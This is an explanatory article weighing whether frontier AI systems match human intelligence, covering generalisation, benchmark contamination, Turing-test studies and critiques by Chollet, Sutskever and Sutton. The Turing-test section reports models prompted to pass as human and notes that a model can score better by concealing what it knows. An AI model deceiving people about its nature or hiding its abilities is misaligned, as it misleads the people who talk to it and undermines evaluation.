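# Are today's AI systems smarter than people? Generalisation, physical skill and practical judgement compared

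## How language models learn, and what lies outside their training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write software, draft documents and work through mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, are already smarter than people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine but still fail at some basic tasks. Some researchers conclude that machines have reached or passed the human level. Others think the models are highly skilled but poor at learning anything new, and still others doubt that people and machines can be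 ranked on a single scale.

Much of this disagreement is about how models handle problems that their training did not cover. "Did not cover" is hard to define, so it helps to know first what the training consists of.

### From raw text to a working agent

A language model is a large network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Training repeats these steps across a huge collection of text. The weights come to encode the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of France, to the extent that they do, because these help with prediction,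 not because anyone writes them in.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, was pre-trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of text.

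This stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. The score can be based on a person's preference. In mathematics and programming, a program can score the attempts by checking the answer or running the code, which makes the process easy to repeat on a very large scale. Laboratories divide up the training differently. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, lists six stages, including a separate one for handling long inputs.

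The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training, and from letting models do more computation when people use them. These later stages can use relatively little text; Olmo 3's came to 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of its pre-training. Models now commonly write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Their training data includes their own attempts at tasks that a developer chose, as well as text that people wrote. Outsiders may never learn what those tasks were, which makes it harder to tell what a model's training covered.

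Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, even during a long conversation. The model can still pick up a task from material in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three worked examples of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle may solve a fourth. It retains nothing from the examples once they are removed from the input.

On its own, a model only turns input into output. To make it act, developers surround it with software called a harness (or "scaffolding"), which gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes a request, for example to run a short program. The harness runs the program, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The harness can also save notes to a file and feed them back in later, which provides a form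 of memory without changing the weights. Continual learning, in which experience during use would lastingly improve the model, is a different and harder problem.

A comparison between machines and people therefore has to specify whether the machine is a model alone or a model with tools. An agent can add two twenty-digit numbers by writing and running a line of code. That is a good way to add, but it shows very little about whether the model can do the sum without running code.

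### Four meanings of "outside"

Addition without a calculator is a handy case, because everyone knows the rule and it is easy to vary.

In the weakest sense, a problem is "outside the training data" if its exact string of characters never occurred there. The sum 4,831,706,295 + 2,695,418,073 very probably never did. There are about 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, more than ten million pairs for every token in Olmo 3's pre-training text, so a collection of that size could include only a tiny fraction of them. A model that reliably gets such sums right cannot be looking them up. But this is a modest kind of novelty, since a child who has learned column addition also solves new sums every day. When researchers say a problem is outside the training distribution, they should mean that it differs from the training data in a way that matters for solving it, not just that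 its exact text is absent.

A problem can also combine familiar parts in a new way. Suppose the training sums include 27 + 35, which carries a 1 from the units to the tens, and 52 + 73, which carries a 1 from the tens to the hundreds, but no sum that does both. Then 67 + 85 needs two familiar steps in a new combination. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) sets up a similar test with strings of letters. If the training string is APPL, then PALP has the same letters in a new order, while APPY contains a letter that wasn't in training. The paper calls PALP "compositional" and reserves "out of distribution" for APPY. Other researchers would apply "out of distribution" to both, so two papers that report out-of-distribution results may not have tested the same thing.

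A third possibility is a shift in some property of the problem, most often its length. For example, a model trains on sums of up to five digits and is then tested on sums of twenty, which require the same procedure but more steps. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives this example alongside the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, where the test adds more disks. Experimenters usually pick a threshold, train only on examples below it, and test on examples above it. They also hold back some examples from below the threshold to check that the model mastered the original task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines length as the number of tokens in the working, with a threshold of 595, and ignores the length of the written expression. The definition matters because 999,999 + 1 is no longer to write than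 111,111 + 1 but requires a carry in every column. Changes of format, such as spelling out the same sum in words or reversing the order of its digits, are also shifts of this kind.

Lastly, the problem may follow a rule that the training data never followed. Suppose every column that overflows carries a 2 instead of a 1. Then 27 + 35 makes 72, and training on ordinary arithmetic becomes a handicap because it points to 62. A tester can state the new rule or give only worked examples and leave the model to infer it. Either way, the model has to rely on in-context learning, because its weights encode the old rule. A milder version appears in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), where particular tokens tend to fill particular roles during training, and the test reverses those roles but keeps the underlying rule. The reversal should cause errors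 in a model that relied on the association between token and role, but not in one that learned the rule.

The borders between these four are not sharp. Carrying and the number 2 are both familiar, so a sceptic could call carry-the-2 arithmetic another combination of familiar parts, but with enough ingenuity almost any success can be described that way. It is more useful to ask which parts the training supplied and how much of the solution the model had to work out.

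### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics often describe this limit by saying that language models interpolate but do not extrapolate. Estimating the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two is interpolation, and estimating it at midnight from the same readings is extrapolation. The distinction is harder to apply when the data have more than one dimension, because "between" then needs a definition.

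The standard one uses the convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the region inside a rubber band that someone has stretched around all of them. In general, a new point *x* lies inside the hull of the training points *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub> if some weighted average of them equals it:

*x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>*x*<sub>N</sub>, with every *w*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and all the *w*<sub>i</sub> adding up to 1.

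A prediction about a point inside the hull or on its edge counts as interpolation, and any other prediction counts as extrapolation. These terms were in use before they were precisely defined. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the same definition and reports, with some surprise, finding no earlier one in the machine-learning literature.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that, under this definition, new points in a space of hundreds of dimensions nearly always fall outside the hull. A point is outside if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction. A line has only two directions, but a high-dimensional space has so many that a new point is very likely to be the most extreme in one of them. For example, no corner of a cube is a weighted average of the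 others, and a cube in *d* dimensions has 2<sup>d</sup> corners. The number of training points has to grow exponentially with the dimension to keep a fair chance that new points land inside the hull, and above roughly 100 dimensions no realistic dataset is big enough.

Their checks used pictures. A photograph in the ImageNet collection is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the training set has about a million photographs. Inside a network, each image becomes a list of 512 numbers in a more orderly space. When Balestriero and colleagues picked ten of those 512 at random, between 90 and 95 per cent of new images fell inside the hull, depending on which of three collections they used. With thirty, the share fell to 14 per cent for handwritten digits and to 1 per cent or less for the other two. So by the textbook definition, image models were extrapolating nearly all the time, even on tasks they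 did superbly, and critics who say a model "only interpolates" must mean something else by the word.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but argues that it is applied to the wrong space. If training points sit at the two ends of a curved wire, every other point on the wire lies between them when measured along the wire, but none lies on the straight line that joins the ends, which is their hull. He compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last internal layer and found that eight, or even four, kept essentially all the information the network needed to classify images. In that smaller space, most new images fell inside the hull. He also found that being inside the hull mattered less than being close to some training example. François Chollet, a researcher who has long criticised equating skill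 with intelligence, similarly argues that the interpolation that matters takes place along the curved surface on which natural data lie. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, since the same prediction can be extrapolation when judged by the hull and close to interpolation when measured along the surface.

That seems correct, so the definition cannot settle anything about intelligence. Whether an input falls outside the training data depends on how one turns the data into points. Freeborn retells an example from Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, in which a network learns to copy its input from even numbers only, and Marcus counts the odd numbers as outside. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8 and so is inside the hull, but if the numbers are written in binary, with one axis per digit, every even number ends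 in 0 and 7 is outside because it ends in 1. The experiments above also concern small image networks, and the right space for a page of text is much less obvious.

The convex hull still appears in the debate. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, define a limit on what language models can do partly by the convex hull of their training data. They suggest constructing the hull in the space of the models' own numerical representations of tokens, which they say typically have between 512 and 8,192 dimensions. With that many dimensions, nearly everything a model writes would lie beyond the supposed limit, including much that is correct.

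### Contamination, and the problem of closed data

The opposite worry is that a problem that looks new was already in the training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in that data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Web scraping can collect the files of a published test, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its solutions. Question-and-answer sets for later training stages may contain close imitations of the test questions. A developer may also add the questions deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard.

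Developers filter test questions out of training data, usually by searching for long runs of matching characters or words, which catches copies but misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that share a test question's logic in different words or code. For example, one test problem asks for a program that flattens a list containing other lists, and the training data held a program that did the same job with a different method and different names. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage data and a 1 per cent sample of its pre-training text, and used a second language model to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of a set of competition problems from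 CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs, so a developer who honestly reports removing the test questions may still have left many duplicates in the data.

They could do this only because Olmo 3 is open. Ai2's November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, promises "full traceability back to training data", and a few other developers offer something similar. Frontier models mostly lack this. A September 2026 CNA report, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, contrasts the institute's release with OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not disclose their data. According to *Gaperon* (2025), outsiders can only trust the developer of a closed model. They can try to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, for example by checking whether it assigns suspiciously high probability to a test question, but *Obscuring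 Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations that found such signals weak for modern models.

Testers are therefore left with three substitutes. They can write problems after a model's training has ended, so that the training data can't contain copies, though it may contain the same problems in different wording. They can keep their questions secret. They can also estimate how much relevant material the training data could have contained. Public code suits this last method because anyone can count it. A model has surely trained on plenty of code in a language with millions of public files, but probably not in a language with only a handful. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses this contrast by proposing esoteric programming languages as probes, with mainstream languages for comparison.

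A count of public files is still only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. It leaves out data the developer bought or generated for reinforcement learning, which could include millions of programs in a language that almost nobody uses. A rare language may also closely resemble a common one. A language with only ten public programs may be Python with the keywords swapped, in which case only the format is new.

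## The view that the best systems already match or exceed human intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Other philosophers immediately disagreed with each other about the paper. Under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the first commenter wrote that this had been true for more than two years, and the second wrote "No, of course not."

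The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Individual people have it.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or a body.
3. People credit each other with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside anyone's head.
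4. The best language models now talk and solve problems well enough to meet the same standard.

If all four hold, the best models have general intelligence. Chen stated the conclusion as a conditional to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." The claim is that models are on a par with individual people. The authors distinguish this from superintelligence, or ability beyond that of any human.

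### What general intelligence does not require

The authors admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, so they work from clear cases. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage in which they treat people as the model case and say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic. People differ from the calculator in breadth, which covers mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and in depth, which means strong performance in those fields and not just a superficial grasp.

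They then drop the requirements that no person could meet. Experts make mistakes in their own subjects, and nobody masters every subject. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't. They suggest that much of the demand for perfection comes from industry, where a system has to be reliable enough to make money. These points are hard to dispute. A company may have good reasons to reject a model that is wrong one time in fifty, but plenty of intelligent people are wrong more often than that.

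The same reasoning applies to "hallucinations", the false statements that models sometimes make with confidence. Chen and his co-authors reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thought this reply used "hallucination" in two different senses, because a model that hallucinates has picked the wrong statistical association and can make errors that no person would make. She is right that the errors differ, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on a model. But strange errors would rule out general intelligence only if intelligence had to work the way it does in humans.

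Another commenter on Leiter Reports thought the bar was too low. The *Nature* article does not require models to match the best number theorist, because no human masters every field, but the commenter objected that a model has far more data, memory and energy than any human. The commenter compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". The objection has force against anyone who claims that models are as *efficient* as people, but it is weaker against the *Nature* argument, which concerns what a system can do regardless of the resources it uses.

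The objection that AI systems lack bodies is harder to answer. The authors point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it measures a system against the tasks that humans do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the radio alien may be intelligent without having *general* intelligence as the authors define it.

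Autonomy raises a similar problem. The authors concede that present models do not form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Will Conner objected in the same discussion that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. Choosing goals is surely one of the cognitive tasks that people do, so the comparison with the Oracle doesn't answer his objection. The authors could repair both premises by narrowing their definition to tasks that a person can do at a keyboard when asked. The definition would then still cover a very broad range of tasks, but not "almost all" of them.

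The *Nature* article adds to the confusion by using the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which many people use for something close to superintelligence. *Turing cycles*, a blog post by a philosopher, objects to equating the two and also doubts that human-level intelligence is a single thing. Definitions of AGI also differ. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025 that an AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a scale from Google DeepMind researchers with a level called "competent AGI", which no deployed system had reached when they published it in 2023. A reader can accept everything the *Nature* article reports about models and still reject its use of the term.

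### What the models have done

Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. The authors claim that current models meet the lower two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

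The best-known evidence for the lowest tier comes from a version of the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025; Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* article) used his three-party design. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They produced 1,023 usable games.

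The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. A minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. A persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted character who was familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

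| Machine and prompt | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona was judged to be the human in 185 of its 254 games, or 73 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The test included ELIZA to check that interrogators weren't simply guessing, and they usually identified it as a machine. GPT-4.5's result was a clear advance on earlier ones. Two years before, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best GPT-4 prompt passed in 49.7 per cent of games, against 66 per cent for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54 per cent against 67.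 The 2024 test was easier for the machine, because each interrogator had only one partner and so no real person to compare it with.

It is unclear how much of this reflects intelligence. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score by changing the model's manner, without changing its weights or improving its ability to reason. In the 2025 games, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk 61 per cent of the time and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators most often cited the style of the messages as the reason for their choice. One picked a witness because it had made an error, which seemed human. A model can therefore do better on this test by hiding what it knows. The median game also had only eight messages, far too few to explore "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as Turing had wanted.

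The experiment does show that people can mistake a model for a human in a short conversation, and the lowest tier requires little more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by the AGI Society, a research society, lists evidence for this model under Turing's test, but all of it comes from earlier GPT models.

The argument depends mostly on the expert tier, where the evidence for it has strengthened since the paper appeared. In the February discussion on Leiter Reports, Franz-Peter Griesmaier pointed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions on which models had scored between 2 and 14 per cent, but those figures were already about a year old. By September, AGI Society listed a score of 57.2 per cent for Astra, using tools. OpenAI also reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection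 of research-level mathematics problems.

Exams and olympiads cover only part of the tier, though, and no olympiad tests practical reasoning. Brian Leiter, the blog's editor, wrote in the same discussion that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He explained that models learn from written opinions, while judges often have decisive reasons that they never write down. He mentioned work by law professors but named no study, so the example proves little by itself, but it illustrates the sort of gap that an exam would miss.

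Gary Marcus, whose odd-and-even example appeared earlier, made a more general objection with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro in a reply published in *Nature*. Introducing a longer version of that reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims that AI already matches human intelligence confuse benchmark scores, which are often gameable, with real-world flexibility. *What General Intelligence Requires* adds that existing benchmarks do not test for everything that general intelligence needs, so rising scores cannot show that a model has it. The fourth premise looks secure for academic problems with checkable answers, but the argument also requires it to hold for practical reasoning, and high exam scores can't show that it does.

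### From behaviour to intelligence

On this view, if a model behaved like an intelligent person in all areas, we should conclude that it is intelligent, as we would about a person. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. We can't observe a colleague's intelligence directly, but we infer it because it explains her conversation and her work better than luck does.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that the article he was answering treats people and models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. Only the human mind is a black box, he wrote, because engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In his view, that principle is enough to explain what a model does, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He argued that establishing AGI would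 require showing behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

Vannacci's rule sets a condition that no machine could meet, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. Oddly, the rule would also mean that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, there would be nothing left for human intelligence to explain. And researchers know less about the mechanism than he suggests. "Token prediction" describes the aim of pre-training, not the steps by which the finished network gets from a question to an answer. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

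The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, give a suitable reply to anything a person might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So behaviour alone can't define intelligence. This seems right as a point about definitions, and it counts against the paper's opening definition. But it doesn't show that language models resemble the table, and a model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers does not, for the reason given earlier. Maudlin adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

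His other, stronger objection is that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. He wrote that a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocery, but should stop trusting a glance after learning that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. Developers likewise train models on enormous numbers of human answers. A correct answer from a person without a phone is therefore better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a model that may have been trained on it.

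This makes the inference for machines depend on the kind of problem, but doesn't refute it. If a model solves a problem when its training supplied neither the answer nor a close variant, intelligence explains its success better than stored human work does. The third premise is still defensible in this weaker form. The evidence for it then has to come mostly from performance outside the training distribution, and an exam score is little evidence of that unless the examiners know what the model trained on.

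### The stronger claims of autumn 2026

People in the industry made bolder statements after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, replied to the launch on the social network X with "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI or named a test for it.

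Brockman's claim was better supported than Huang's because OpenAI had published results, including a very high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. However, ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions against treating such a score as proof of AGI. Huang's post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentioned the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra and 400,000 more processors "coming online next". The number of processors used to train a model doesn't measure its intelligence, only how much computing went into it. The post was Huang's second declaration of the year that AGI had arrived. He based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

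Both men have a great deal of money at stake. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was 96 billion dollars, 89 billion of it from its data-centre division, according to *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. OpenAI sells access to Astra, and declaring AGI has also had contractual consequences for the company. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains that, under an agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Brockman gave his statement as a personal opinion.

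Brockman and Huang could still be right. But if Chen and his co-authors were right in February, AGI existed before Astra. If Brockman and Huang meant something more demanding by AGI, they needed to say what Astra could do that earlier models could not, and why that made it AGI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on 2 November at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. He said the smartest scientists were still mostly ahead of AI when 2026 began, but "now it's mostly smarter than them", Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* reports. This goes well beyond parity with an individual person. The smartest scientists make the breakthroughs of the superhuman tier, which the *Nature* article did not claim any model had reached.

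Altman offered no concrete evidence for the comparison, according to a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. The most obvious support would be OpenAI's mathematics, above all its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In September, AGI Society noted that the proof still awaited independent scrutiny, and that an unreleased internal model had produced it, while Astra had helped to formalise and check it. When Altman says "AI", then, he may be comparing the combined achievements of several systems with those of a single scientist. A commenter on Leiter Reports had raised this difficulty in February by asking what the "it" is when people ask whether it is intelligent.

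OpenAI announced partnerships with the Emirati technology group G42 and the state oil company ADNOC at the same event, so Altman was speaking to customers. He also told them that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs. This is much more modest than his claim about scientists, and the two are hard to reconcile unless "smarter" means something narrow, such as being better at solving problems that someone else has already stated clearly.

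## The view that they are highly skilled but learn and generalise worse than people

People who hold this view can accept nearly all the test results above. They agree that the best models beat most people at maths and programming, but they don't think these skills are a measure of intelligence. In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, said models were obviously better than the average person at language, maths and coding, and then asked whether they were better at learning.

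### Chollet's measure

François Chollet gave this view its best-known definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that most AI tests measure skill, which developers can increase by writing their own knowledge into a program, as the builders of early chess programs did, or by training it on an enormous number of examples. A high score then reflects how much preparation went into the system, but not how well it would cope with something nobody had prepared it for. ARC Prize, which runs tests built on Chollet's ideas, warns that unlimited prior knowledge or training data hides a system's own ability to generalise.

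Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little prior knowledge and experience a learner needs to become good at new tasks. His full formula comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Without its weights and averages, the formula gives a learner this much credit for one task:

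credit = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Intelligence is then roughly the average credit over a range of tasks. The terms have particular meanings:

- *Skill* is the level of performance the learner reaches.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the training examples did not supply. It is near 0 if the best solution to the training examples also solves the test, and near 1 if that solution is almost no help.
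- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the learner already had at the start.
- *Experience* is the new, relevant information that the learner received while practising. Repeating an old lesson adds nothing.

Suppose two learners take up an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80 per cent of their test games. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. Anna practises for 20 games and gets 10 units of new information from them. Ben practises for 2,000 games and gets 190 units, because his later games mostly repeat earlier ones. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, their credit is:

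Anna: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.02

Ben: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 190) = 0.002

A test of skill would rank them equal, but Anna gets ten times as much credit. Suppose Ben's 2,000 games included nearly every situation in the test. He would have little left to work out, so his generalisation difficulty might be only 0.05, and his credit would fall to 0.0002. Heavy practice can therefore lower a learner's credit in two ways, by adding experience and by making the test easier.

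A language model that picks up the same game from three worked examples looks a lot like Anna, but pre-training may have given it thousands of pages about card games. That text can count as priors, since the model had it before the first example, or as experience, if the learner is the whole training process. Both are in the formula's denominator, so the text reduces the model's credit either way. The same applies to people, who bring what they have gained from evolution and from years of other card games.

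Nobody can calculate this measure for a frontier model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task and outsiders don't know what the model was trained on. Testers can only approximate the measure, for example by choosing tasks that need very little prior knowledge.

The definition itself is also disputed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. One speaker thinks of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The doubt seems reasonable. Someone who needs an operation wants a surgeon who operates well and cares little how quickly the surgeon learned, though efficient learning becomes important when the surgeon finds something that no textbook describes.

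Chollet and the philosophers who wrote in *Nature* may both be right, because they measure different things. A system could match an educated adult in breadth and depth and still learn very inefficiently. Such a system would not be AGI by ARC Prize's definition, which requires matching the learning efficiency of humans.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before he left to start Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this "super obvious" and reported no experiment. He started from two observations that he found hard to reconcile with high test scores.

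One of Sutskever's observations was that a model can alternate between two bugs when asked to fix a program. A user points out a bug, and the model apologises and makes a repair that introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever also observed that models were doing very well on difficult tests, but he thought their effect on the economy was far smaller than those scores suggested.

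Sutskever offered two explanations. The first, which he called more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The second concerned the choice of training material. Developers pre-train models on all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to choose which tasks to include. Sutskever had heard that every company had teams producing new tasks, and he suspected that these teams took inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the public tests they wanted the next model to look good on. A model can then practise thousands of tasks of the same kind as the test without ever seeing the test itself, so this differs from contamination in the ordinary sense.

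Such practice would do little harm if it also made the model better at everything else. Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming, in which people solve set problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them.

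The example of the two students illustrates the same point as that of Anna and Ben. Chollet's measure describes how the two reached their current level of skill, while Sutskever also uses that history to predict how they will do at a *different* job, which makes his claim testable.

Patel suggested that if practice in competitions doesn't teach a model to write good software in general, developers could add training tasks that reward good software, and keep adding tasks for each new need. The alternative he described was to find a method that lets a model learn from one kind of task and improve at others. The disagreement depends a good deal on whether the first strategy can ever cover enough tasks. A student who has practised 10,000 hours in every field that employers care about may not need the second student's talent unless the job changes.

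A different objection is that the comparison is unfair to AI systems because evolution did much of people's training. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement. He attributed to Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, the point that a young person learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. But Sutskever thought that at the age of five, when he had seen very little of the world, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Learning to drive that quickly therefore depends on a visual system that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape, so in Chollet's terms the learner has large priors.

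Evolution can't have prepared people for programming or advanced mathematics in the same way, because these are far too recent. People still learn them reliably from little data, and Sutskever took this as a sign that they have a better way of learning, not just a head start from evolution. The argument is good but not decisive, because mathematics and programming may reuse older abilities, such as planning or keeping track of who did what. In that case, evolution did supply part of the solution. Sutskever also allowed that human neurons might do more computation than researchers assume.

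Sutskever hinted that the better method might include a value function, which estimates how well things are going along the way. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it could learn sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever thought learner drivers have a robust value function too, and notice a bad turn without an instructor. But he also said that a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, and he regarded poor generalisation as the more fundamental problem. He said he had ideas about how to solve it but wouldn't discuss them in public.

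The economic observation is the weakest part of his case. A small effect in 2025 could reflect slow adoption, because companies may take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, however intelligent it is. Large revenues would not refute him either, since he told Patel that AI companies could earn a stupendous amount even if their technical approach stalled.

### Learning from consequences and learning on the job

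Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, makes a more radical criticism. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, while an intelligent agent learns what will happen if it acts. An animal tries something, sees the result and changes its behaviour. A language model in use gets no signal about whether its reply was right, and its weights don't change if the user responds in an unexpected way.

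Sutton connected this to goals, since he regards intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve them. He argued that without a goal, no reply is better than another. Patel answered that a model does have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal in any substantive sense, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

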